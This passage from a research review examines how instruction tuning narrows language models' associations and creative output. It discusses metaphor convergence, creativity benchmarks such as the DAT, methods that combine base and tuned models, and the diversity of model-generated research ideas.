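|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh, Olmo 3.1 32B | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Parikh, Olmo 3 7B | 62% | 49% | 47% |
| Parikh, Tulu 3 8B | 75% | 73% | 77% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, reasoning branch | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, direct-answer branch | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Liu, Zephyr | 93% | 86% | Not used |

SFT caused more narrowing than any other stage in every case except Zephyr, where SFT and DPO caused about the same amount. Liu still calls DPO the main cause in Zephyr, because the number of questions on which all ten answers fell into one cluster rose from 0 to 3 after SFT and from 3 to 8 after DPO. These counts are too small to rank the two stages with confidence.

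Parikh's figures probably overstate the effect of SFT on associations, since some of the change comes from the model learning to answer at all. The base version of Tulu 3 gave the answer most common among 105 tuned models only 5% of the time. The effect of DPO on Tulu 3 depended on the task. DPO hardly changed the entropy of the model's one-word answers, but West and Potts found that it made the model's choices in games more predictable.

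The two Olmo branches suggest that the content of the SFT data matters as much as the method. After SFT on answers written by two models, the reasoning branch kept 38% of the base model's variety. The direct-answer branch started from that narrowed model, and a second round of SFT, on answers from a wider range of sources, raised variety to 62% of the base level. DPO then reduced variety by 23 percentage points in this branch but by only 4 in the reasoning branch, where little remained. Some of the recovery may come from the retraining itself rather than the new data, but the recovery still shows that SFT doesn't always narrow a model.

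Karouzos and colleagues also studied models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but without SFT or DPO. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. In another test, the researchers made the reasoning models answer without reasoning first, but this did not restore the lost variety.

### Favourites that training did not teach

Fortier and colleagues designed a second experiment to test whether SFT creates convergence or exposes it. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is the thing the topic is compared to. The metaphors did not include the five topics the researchers planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or vehicles that might bias the results, such as "river".

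They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. For four topics, one vehicle was clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. The metaphors for hope were more varied. Another sentence pattern, "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", produced similar favourites, but the answers converged less. The training examples contained none of these answers, so the model must have learned the preferences earlier. A small reservation is that Claude, itself a tuned model, wrote the thirty metaphors, and their style might have favoured some vehicles.

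Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the vehicle the model already favoured, that vehicle appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors. When it used the model's sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle appeared in only 1% to 12%. When the added metaphors used food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model never adopted them.

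Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it, but their follow-up experiment contradicts the second point. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training data, the model did learn to use it. The copies made up less than 1% of the examples, although training passed through the data about 14 times. SFT can therefore introduce convergence on a new output, but an implausible output needs more repetition than a plausible one.

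The researchers reply that even one example is a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their tuning data. This is a good argument that much convergence begins before SFT, but SFT could still create more, especially since real SFT datasets contain millions of examples and may repeat some patterns thousands of times.

The food metaphors also had an effect that the conclusion leaves out. The table shows how often the favourite vehicle appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment but updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set.

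| Topic and favourite | No example on the topic | One example with the favourite | One example with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The most common metaphor vehicle for each of the five topics became less frequent after a single food example, even though the model never used the food vehicle. With 100 metaphors per topic, the four-point drops could be chance, but the 47-point drop for nostalgia is far too large to be sampling error. These figures give some reason to think that more diverse tuning data could help, although Fortier and colleagues suggest it might not directly solve the problem of uniform answers.

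### Making a base model converge

The same researchers tried to produce convergence without any training. They gave three base models the line "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and equivalent lines for the other topics. The continuations were varied and often messy. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the line, Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87% of samples, while Olmo 3 7B called it a thief in 85% and Qwen3 8B in 76%.

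Time is an extreme case, so the figure of 87% is a poor guide to how strongly base models converge in general. For the other four topics, the favourite's share ranged from 16% to 56% and averaged about a third. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, of the twelve topics they tested, time drew the least varied metaphors from individual tuned models.

Three familiar metaphors, such as "Life is a journey with no final destination", produced similar but slightly weaker convergence without an assistant's greeting. The effect depended heavily on the choice of examples. With one set of well-known comparisons, 82% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river and 17% to a thief. With less conventional comparisons to a library, a garden and a kettle, only 27% compared time to a river, and 71% compared it to one of 26 other things.

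A base model seems to match the kind of text in the prompt, so clichés lead to more clichés. The greeting may work the same way, as a sign that conventional text will follow. It may also lead the model to imitate chatbot conversations in its training data. In that case, some of the convergence in a base model would come from earlier tuned models whose answers ended up on the web. Fortier and colleagues mention a related possible explanation for why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others.

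Yang and colleagues narrowed a base model's output by inserting a few words from a tuned model. The base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the answers, but whenever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word. Most of these words came near the beginning of an answer, and the branching factor fell quickly afterwards. The researchers suggest that tuning mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already write.

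However, the procedure inserts the tuned model's words where the base model is least certain, and any sensible word there might make the rest of the answer easier to predict. Inserting the base model's own words at the same points would show how much depends on the words coming from the tuned model.

Lake and colleagues had already shown that prompting can make a base model reproduce a tuned model's answers, not just reduce their variety. When the prompt included example answers and rough hints about the content, the base model's answers were as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's answers were to one another. This shows that the base model can give those answers, but not that it is likely to give them without such a prompt. A model trained on a vast range of text can imitate many kinds of writing if the prompt describes them well enough.

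### Revealed or introduced

Parikh tested base models more directly by taking about six of the tuned models' most common answers in each category and measuring the probability a base model gave each one. The base models already ranked the tuned models' most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. A base model that rarely produces "oak" when asked for a tree may therefore still give it a higher probability than the tuned models' other common answers.

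The base and SFT versions of Olmo 3.1 32B both ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories, but the favourite's share of the candidates' total probability rose from 44% to 58% with SFT. This looks like sharpening, although it came from SFT rather than preference tuning. The test considers only answers that tuned models tend to give, so it would miss a tree that the base model ranks above all six candidates.

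The request to "pick a word" gave a different result. Among the 105 tuned models, 46% of answers were "serendipity", but the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 attempts. After SFT, "serendipity" was the model's most common answer, at 14%. DPO reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

The preference for "serendipity" may come from the SFT data. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million examples, and a simulated random-word tool in the data returns it more often than any other word. The base model never said it in 199 attempts, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so SFT may have made a rare answer more common rather than created a new one. Even then, the rate would have increased at least ninefold, which is hard to describe as revealing an existing favourite.

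The most common metaphors also changed. Given the assistant's greeting, the base version of Llama 3.1 most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to light. After the fine-tuning that taught only the format, it most often compared them to a photograph, a map and a compass. Only two of the most common metaphors, the river and the shadow, stayed the same. The two versions received different prompts, which could explain some of the changes.

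Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several sets of favourites, and that the prompt or the SFT data determines which set appears. This account explains the results better than a single hidden preference would. It also makes the claim that convergence is "latent" less striking, because a base model that can converge in many directions is still broader than a tuned model that usually converges in one.

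### Changes inside the model

Researchers can look in a model's hidden states for signs that tuning changed its stored associations and not just its word choice, but most of the relevant studies examined only tuned models.

Schiekiera and colleagues included no base models. Word similarities in hidden states correlated at only 0.18 with those in responses for free associations, compared with 0.43 when the model chose related words from a list. Finding that free associations were concentrated on fewer words after tuning would therefore not show that word similarities in the hidden states had changed.

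In the same study, a model's hidden similarities correlated at 0.74 with the average of the other seven models'. Models from different developers evidently share much of this structure, so a single tuning recipe probably didn't produce it. But the study didn't include base versions, so it can't show what tuning in general adds or removes.

The interpretability study of animal fluency by Lacosse and colleagues also lacks a base-model comparison, because it used only instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. The models' lists switched to a different kind of animal less often than people's did, with average switch ratios of 0.40 for the models and 0.55 for people. The researchers then ran the 70B model on people's lists and converted the hidden states at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

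Beyond about the fortieth layer, the model's predictions differed depending on whether the person was about to switch to another kind of animal. The average probability of a token for the current kind was 0.0035 when the person stayed with it and 0.0008 when the person switched. The probability of other kinds rose only from 0.0005 to 0.0007, so the main sign of a switch was the drop for the current kind. A tendency to stay with one kind that appears this late might reflect how the model selects words rather than how it stores concepts, but a base model could have the same tendency.

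Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, included two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used brain scans of 170 people thinking of creative uses for objects. For pairs of objects, they compared how similar the brain activity was with how similar a model's hidden states were, separately for ideas that raters had judged more and less creative.

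Before the models began to answer, the base and tuned versions matched brain activity about equally well for more creative and less creative ideas. Differences appeared once the models had written their answers. The ordinary tuned Llama model matched the activity behind both kinds of idea, while a version trained for creativity reliably matched only the activity behind the more creative ones. A version trained on another model's reasoning correlated negatively with that activity. The base and ordinary tuned versions of Qwen showed no consistent pattern.

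This would fit a change in expression rather than in stored knowledge, but the evidence is indirect. Two models can resemble the brain equally well and still differ from each other. Also, after a model answers, its hidden states partly reflect the text it has just written, and that text differed between versions.

Tuning does change some things inside a model. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tried to predict the length of a model's answer from its hidden state at the end of the prompt. In five tuned models, the predictions explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. In the base versions of Llama and Qwen, they were less accurate than always guessing the average length. The paper attributes this difference to a response strategy that tuning introduces, but base models' answers may simply vary unpredictably in length. The result doesn't show whether tuning changes which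 ideas a model connects.

A more direct test would measure how similar words' hidden states are to one another in a base model, then repeat the measurement with the same words in its tuned version. Schiekiera and colleagues calculated some of their similarities by averaging each word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences. This method suits base models well because it doesn't require them to follow instructions.

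## Tests of idea generation when quality counts

A model that repeats itself can still be a better source of ideas than a more varied model if most of what the varied model writes is useless. Comparing them requires measuring quality as well as variety. Many researchers have used tests that psychologists designed for people, but these do not always work the same way for language models.

### Two creativity tests

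In the Alternate Uses Task, a person or model lists creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Raters, or a program trained on human ratings, score the uses for originality and sometimes for usefulness. GPT-4o was about as original as the average psychology student on this task.

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score compares the embeddings of the first seven valid nouns. It is the average, over all 21 pairs, of

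100 × (1 − cosine)

where the cosine is high if two nouns have similar meanings. Among people, DAT scores correlate with results on the Alternate Uses Task, although a list of unrelated nouns has no use in itself.

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave both tests to 14 chat models in early 2025. On the Alternate Uses Task, every model did better than the average person, with mean scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles. But only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the level of the top tenth of people.

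On the DAT, the models' means ranged from the 23rd to the 82nd percentile. Naming the test in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean from the 49th to the 78th percentile, even though the rules for the list stayed the same. The model may have learned from its training data what kind of list scores well.

### Random words beat every model

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared 15 chat models with two baselines they considered to have no creative ability. One was a program that drew ten nouns at random from a dictionary. For the other, they told the same models to maximise their DAT score, without explaining that the words should differ. No model family beat the random nouns at any temperature, and most families scored higher when told to maximise the score than with the ordinary instructions.

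Random nouns score well on the DAT because two words from a large dictionary are rarely related. People can't easily pick words at random, so a person with a high score has probably moved beyond their usual associations, but a program can get the same score without having any associations. We therefore learn more about the test than about the models from this result. A base model could likewise score well just by drifting off topic.

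The second baseline is less convincing because the same models wrote both sets of lists, and it is unclear why only one set should count as uncreative. It does support Haase and colleagues' finding that knowing the test helps.

Nakajima and colleagues then revised the test into the Conditional DAT, which requires ten nouns that differ from one another but are all associated with a given cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a list that included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A list's novelty is its ordinary DAT score, and its appropriateness is the average of 100 × (1 + cosine) between the cue and each noun. The researchers ranked models by novelty alone, but included only models whose lists for 539 cues were significantly more appropriate than random nouns.

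Small, fast models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, generally scored higher than large ones. Larger models, such as GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to give more appropriate but less novel words. No model family was best at both appropriateness and novelty.

Every model qualified, so the ranking still rewarded words less related to the cue. Some trade-off between appropriateness and novelty is also unavoidable. If every noun has a cosine of *c* with the cue and the nouns have nothing else in common, the cosine between any two of them is *c*². Raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore raises appropriateness from 130 to 150 but lowers novelty from 91 to 75, so a model can look less creative simply because its nouns are closer to the cue.

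Nakajima and colleagues suggest that alignment made the larger models more conservative. Raising the temperature hardly changed the novelty of output from models such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it clearly increased novelty for several smaller models. They present this explanation only as a hypothesis, because they tested no base models and the large and small models differ in many ways besides alignment.

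### Counting only usable ideas

Counting the different ideas that are good enough to use combines variety and quality more directly. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each suggest ten ways to reuse an old ladder.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 10 | 10 |
| Different ideas | 10 | 4 |
| Different ideas that are usable | 2 | 3 |
| Usable ideas per suggestion | 0.2 | 0.3 |

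The base model's ideas are two and a half times as varied, but the tuned model supplies more usable ones. This can reverse with more suggestions. If the base model keeps producing two new usable ideas in every ten suggestions and the tuned model only repeats its four ideas, then after twenty suggestions the base model has four usable ideas and the tuned model has three. Someone then has to find those four among sixteen bad ones, so a base model is more attractive when ideas are easy to check.

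The last row of the table is effective semantic diversity, a measure from *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 programming tasks. The tasks described the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what the program does with it. A program counted as usable if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as the same idea if they returned the same results. Stories can't be checked this way, so for 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and their similarity to each other.

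The models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1, and tuned versions of both. The table shows how the preference-tuned versions compared with the others, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the preference-tuned versions were more varied.

| Comparison | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, counting quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, against base models | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Programs, against SFT models | −1.86 | +0.77 |
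| Stories, against base models | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| Stories, against SFT models | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Taking quality into account reverses the result in all four comparisons. Among the usable programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Preference tuning narrowed the range of programs, but it increased the number of usable ones enough to make up for this.

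The size of the reversal depends on how the measures weight quality. For stories, the score of a pair is the product of the two quality ratings and the difference between the stories, all on scales from 0 to 1. Because quality enters the product twice, a large improvement in quality can outweigh a large loss of variety. Two stories that each have a quality of 0.8 and differ by 0.3 score 0.19, while two that each have a quality of 0.3 and differ by 0.8 score 0.07.

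For programs, Shypula and colleagues also define a version of the measure that compares answers in pairs. As printed, it counts a working program and a broken one as two different ideas. A set of ten programs scores 0.2 if one works, and 0.56 if five work and do exactly the same thing, although there is only one usable idea in either case. If the comparisons used this version, part of the tuned models' lead could come from writing more working programs, whether or not those programs differed. The standard for a usable program was also low, since a program that returns its input unchanged would pass.

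A smaller comparison shows how large the two differences can be. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended chatbot requests from Llama-3-8B and its tuned version, grouped answers with the same meaning, and scored quality with a reward model.

| Version | Different answers out of ten | Average quality score |
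|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the tuned model scored 5.95 times as high on quality. These ratios don't show that tuning gained more than it lost, because the quality ratio depends on where the scale starts. Adding five points to every score would reduce it to 2.0 without changing any answer. The reward model may also favour the style of tuned models, since it learned from the same kind of preferences as they did. Counting usable ideas would require knowing how many of the base model's eight different answers were good, which can't be worked out from averages.

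### Similar ideas from different companies

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested how much asking models from several companies would help someone who finds one model repetitive. They compared 102 people with seven chat models, each from a different developer, on the two tests described above and on Forward Flow. In Forward Flow, participants are given a starting word, such as "candle", and produce a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before, so it is close to a free association task.

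Individually, the models scored as well as people or better. But their answers were much more similar to one another's than people's were, even after the researchers controlled for differences in the form of the answers. Asking the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's. All seven models had been tuned, and they probably learned from much of the same text, so the study can't show whether tuning or shared text made their answers similar.

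In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 50 answers per request from each model. Using an embedding model to measure similarity, they found that the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, though both were Qwen models from the same company.

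The similarities between models are less striking than they look, because the lower end of that range is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers that express different ideas. Of those pairs, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The models still converge somewhat, because pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

Neither group compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have used this comparison since antiquity, so they might favour it too. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

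*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures to separate what models write from how they write it. Current models expressed similar content but differed in vocabulary and in how they organised an answer. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike, but answers from different models did not. Switching to another company's model may therefore change the style of the suggestions more than the ideas.

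### Asking for variety

The simplest remedies change only the prompt. One is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed to counter typicality bias. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking a model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The user then draws one at random using those probabilities, which gives less typical jokes a chance of being chosen.

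Asking for probabilities may add little to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all possible answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities raised the share of correct answers that Llama 8B found from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's share from 92.8% to 87.2%. When the instructions were in a system message, adding probabilities raised both shares, Llama's from 83.0% to 89.3% and GPT-4o's from 76.3% to 77.6%. Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list, in which a model avoids repeating itself. Tuned models did this when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once.

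Other prompts ask for originality directly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five, including one that told the model to play a poet known for startling images and one that told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. These shares exclude answers that didn't clearly express any one idea, and such answers rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers did not measure the metaphors' quality.

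Roles can add more variety if they differ enough from one another. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite descriptions of imaginary people, and kept the descriptions whose embeddings were far from all the others. Another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, then took the Alternate Uses Task in these roles.

Compared with a prompt that gave only the task, the roles increased the diversity of the answers by 78.8%, originality by 26.1% and overall creativity by 13.9%. About 98.5% of the answers were still valid. However, a language model judged the answers, and a valid answer isn't necessarily useful. The demographic roles in the fluency studies had little effect, perhaps because descriptions of age and education are too similar to lead a model to different ideas.

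### Combining a base model with its tuned version

Wang and colleagues tried to combine the base model's variety with the tuned model's quality in the same answer. Their method, BACo, runs both models and chooses which one supplies each word. In one version, the tuned model supplies punctuation and formatting. For other words, BACo uses the base model when its most likely next word has a probability below a set threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. Otherwise, it uses the tuned model. Raising the threshold increases the base model's share of the text.

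This is almost the reverse of the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a tuned model supplied words where the base model was uncertain and narrowed the base model's output. BACo, with its best rule for switching, improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that didn't require training. The method requires running two models at once, and many developers don't release their base models.

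Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) tested BACo on story writing with four pairs of models in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*. By one measure, its stories were more varied in meaning than the tuned model's for two pairs and less varied for the other two. They were less relevant to the prompt for three of the four pairs. But BACo is meant to let users choose a balance between variety and quality, and these results cover only one such balance per pair.

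Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, combined a base model and its tuned version into a single model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2. The researchers took the layers nearest the input from the tuned version and the rest from the base version, without averaging any weights. They tried every possible switch point between the two in a Llama 2 pair and a Qwen 2.5 pair.

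The merged models' answers varied more in meaning than the tuned version's at almost every cut point. In most settings, merging also balanced variety and quality better than raising the temperature did. For Llama 2, quality generally fell as more layers came from the base model. The researchers measured quality only on translation and summarisation, so the effect on story quality is unknown. They also used plain prompts without a chat format, which is probably why the tuned version of Qwen did worse than its base version on both tasks.

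### Training one model to switch

Sahu and colleagues wanted the benefits of switching without running two models. They used BACo to generate 12,000 answers to writing prompts, put markers around the passages that came from the base model, and trained the tuned model on the results. The new model inserts the markers itself where it switches to writing more like a base model. Human raters judged its stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of comparisons.

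The table compares the tuned models before and after this training. Variety is the average difference in meaning between stories written for the same prompt, and GPT-5 mini rated relevance from 1 to 5.

| Model | Variety before | Variety after | Relevance before | Relevance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 | 0.458 | 3.99 | 3.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.290 | 0.395 | 4.26 | 3.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.250 | 0.295 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
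| Qwen 3 8B | 0.399 | 0.369 | 3.36 | 3.02 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.253 | 0.301 | 4.76 | 4.01 |

Variety rose in four of the five models, but relevance fell in all five, by about half a point on average. Coherence ratings also fell in all five, though usually by less. These declines contradict the abstract's claim that the method doesn't sacrifice quality. However, a separate model trained on human judgements of writing scored four of the five higher, so the stories may have been better written but followed the prompt less closely.

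The training also helped with mathematics, where problems have right answers. Sahu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen 3 8B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which depends on a model trying different solutions. The version that had first learned to switch scored about 4% to 5% higher on two mathematics tests.

### Lost associations or hidden ones

These remedies provide different evidence about the tuned model. BACo and the merged models use parts of the base model, so they would produce more variety even if tuning had completely erased associations. The model that learned to switch was trained on text from a base model and might have learned missing associations from that text.

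Prompting a tuned model or assigning it a role doesn't change its weights. If the model gives an idea only when assigned a role, the knowledge behind that idea must have survived tuning. The results for roles are therefore the clearest evidence that at least some associations are hard to reach rather than lost.

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed model weights without any training. They gave six tuned models short creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and contrasting ones, such as "Be precise", and looked for weights that mattered much more for the creative prompts. They measured a weight's importance by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reached it. They then enlarged the weights that were important only for the creative prompts.

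This raised DAT scores by up to 14 percentile points. But the researchers chose each model's settings by its DAT score, which exaggerates the gain, and the DAT also rewards random words. The results on the Alternate Uses Task are more convincing, because people rated the answers and the researchers hadn't used the task to choose the settings. Originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and ratings of surprise by 0.43, but usefulness fell. The researchers also found signs that they couldn't separate the weights for divergent thinking from those for factual reasoning, so strengthening one may affect the other.

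Originality improved without any new examples, which also suggests that tuning leaves some unusual associations in place. However, none of these studies checked whether the more original ideas were the ones that tuning had made rare. Giving a tuned model a role could lead it to produce ideas that its base version seldom would, while the ideas that tuning had made rare stayed rare.

A researcher could check this by collecting usable ideas that a base model gives often and its tuned version almost never gives, then testing whether roles or other prompts make the tuned version give them. The prompts must not mention the ideas, because a model can repeat an idea from its prompt without having made the association. If the ideas return, tuning had made them hard to reach. If they don't, tuning may have erased them, or the researcher may not have tried the right prompt.

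## What narrower output means for research done with models

A bad research idea can waste months of work, so researchers who ask models for ideas need quality as well as variety. Several studies have measured one or the other on real research topics.

### High ratings and many duplicates

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 experts in language processing each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and 79 experts rated all the proposals without knowing which were which. The agent's proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' proposals.

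To find its best ideas, the agent had first generated 4,000 short ones on each topic. Its prompt included the earlier titles and an instruction not to repeat them. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 ideas per topic were not duplicates, and that number had nearly stopped growing. People would also repeat themselves if they had to write 4,000 ideas on one topic, and the study has no human figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether 200 is low.

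An agent with few distinct ideas could still get high ratings, because the reviewers saw only its top-ranked proposals. Each of the 49 experts submitted one idea, and 37 of them thought theirs up for the study. On average, the experts placed their submitted idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The ratings also predicted results poorly. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers rated blind.

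| Average rating out of 10 | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, after experiments | People's ideas, as proposals | People's ideas, after experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the people's on all three ratings. They also ended up with lower ratings, but with 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. Counting usable ideas by reading proposals will therefore probably overstate what a model contributes to research.

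### One habit applied everywhere

Both studies used a model from 2024. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested nine newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and, for each, identified four to eight earlier works it had built on. They gave the models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and had them propose a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted the models' ideas and those of the published papers by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

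Connecting separate lines of work motivated 12% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of each model's. Merging or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and in 23% to 39% of the models'. The scheme has seven kinds of motivation, and by an entropy-based measure the human ideas were as varied as 6.1 equally common kinds, while the models' were as varied as 2.9 to 4.4.

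The task may have encouraged this preference. The prompt told models to look for gaps across the papers, and anyone given six abstracts and asked for one idea is likely to combine them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but the models still worked from a short reading list. The papers' authors could draw on years of experience and failed experiments. The comparison is also between one model and thousands of research teams, a mismatch that the fluency and association studies had on a smaller scale.

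When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the share of its ideas that connected separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71%. Both figures come from the same tuned model, so a difference in training doesn't explain the increase.

These results do not fit well with Mednick's theory, which describes creative thinking as the combination of remote ideas, because the models' ideas are alike in how often they combine things. The verb "integrate" summed up 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the human ones, while "replace" summed up 1% and 9%. People more often picked out one faulty part of a method and changed it. A model could have short paths between distant concepts and still connect every pair in the same way, and a semantic network would not show that repetition.

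Individual ideas can still be good when output is narrow at this level. The sorting model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals as slightly more specific than the human ones and less formulaic in wording.

### How many hypotheses are in ten answers

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four developers for hypotheses that would extend 102 papers in materials science and biology. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which gives the effective number of different answers. Ten hypotheses about a materials paper scored 2.9 when they came from one model and 3.6 when they came from ten. For biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

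The score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, after dividing the matrix by the number of answers. If ten answers all have the same similarity *s* to one another, one eigenvalue is (1 + 9*s*)/10 and the other nine are (1 − *s*)/10. The average similarity between one model's hypotheses about a materials paper was 0.72, which gives a score of 3.1. Between hypotheses from different developers' models it was 0.64, which gives 3.8. The scores therefore add little to the average similarities, and a score of 3.1 doesn't mean that ten answers contain about three hypotheses.

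Those similarities have a high minimum because all the hypotheses concern the same paper. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 or slightly more even when their ideas differed. If the same is true of hypotheses, ten entirely different ones would score only 3.2. The finding that ten models offer little more variety than one is more secure, since the same minimum applies to both figures.

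Bisht and colleagues attribute the similarity to preference tuning, but they tested no base models. They also argue that models learn a field's consensus from its published literature, which would affect a base model too. They worry that models asked about solid battery materials will keep proposing the few families that dominate the literature, but their experiment did not test this.

### Searching for ideas that are feasible but not obvious

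Some researchers have stopped relying on a model to choose which ideas to combine. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) broke 7,339 papers on language models into short statements of technique or insight and grouped these into 2,457 recurring "idea atoms". A research direction combines three atoms, so there are about 2.5 billion possible directions, nearly all of which make no sense.

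They trained two small models to search this space. One learned which atoms occur together in papers, and its probabilities served as a measure of coherence. The other learned which atoms occur together in the work of individual researchers, and directions it considered unlikely counted as hard for the community to think of. The search drew 10,000 directions from the coherence model, ranked them on both measures and kept the best 300 by the combined score

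1/(60 + coherence rank) + 1/(60 + rank for being non-obvious)

For comparison, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro each received the full list of atoms 300 times, with a request for new but feasible combinations. Both repeatedly chose from a small set of atoms, while the search used a wide range. The search's directions shared an average of 1.66 out of three atoms with the nearest real paper, more than the chat models' directions did. Random combinations averaged 1.01.

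The coherence model learned only to predict the next atom, much as a base model learns to predict the next token. But the search also penalised obvious directions, so we can't credit the variety to the lack of tuning alone.

Another weakness is that the combined score gives 0.0166 to a direction that ranks 1st for coherence and 5,000th for being non-obvious, but only 0.0125 to one that ranks 100th on both. The selected directions may therefore be mostly ones that do very well on a single measure, although the method is meant to find ones that do well on both. No person rated the ideas, and overlap with existing papers is a limited test of whether a new direction would work.

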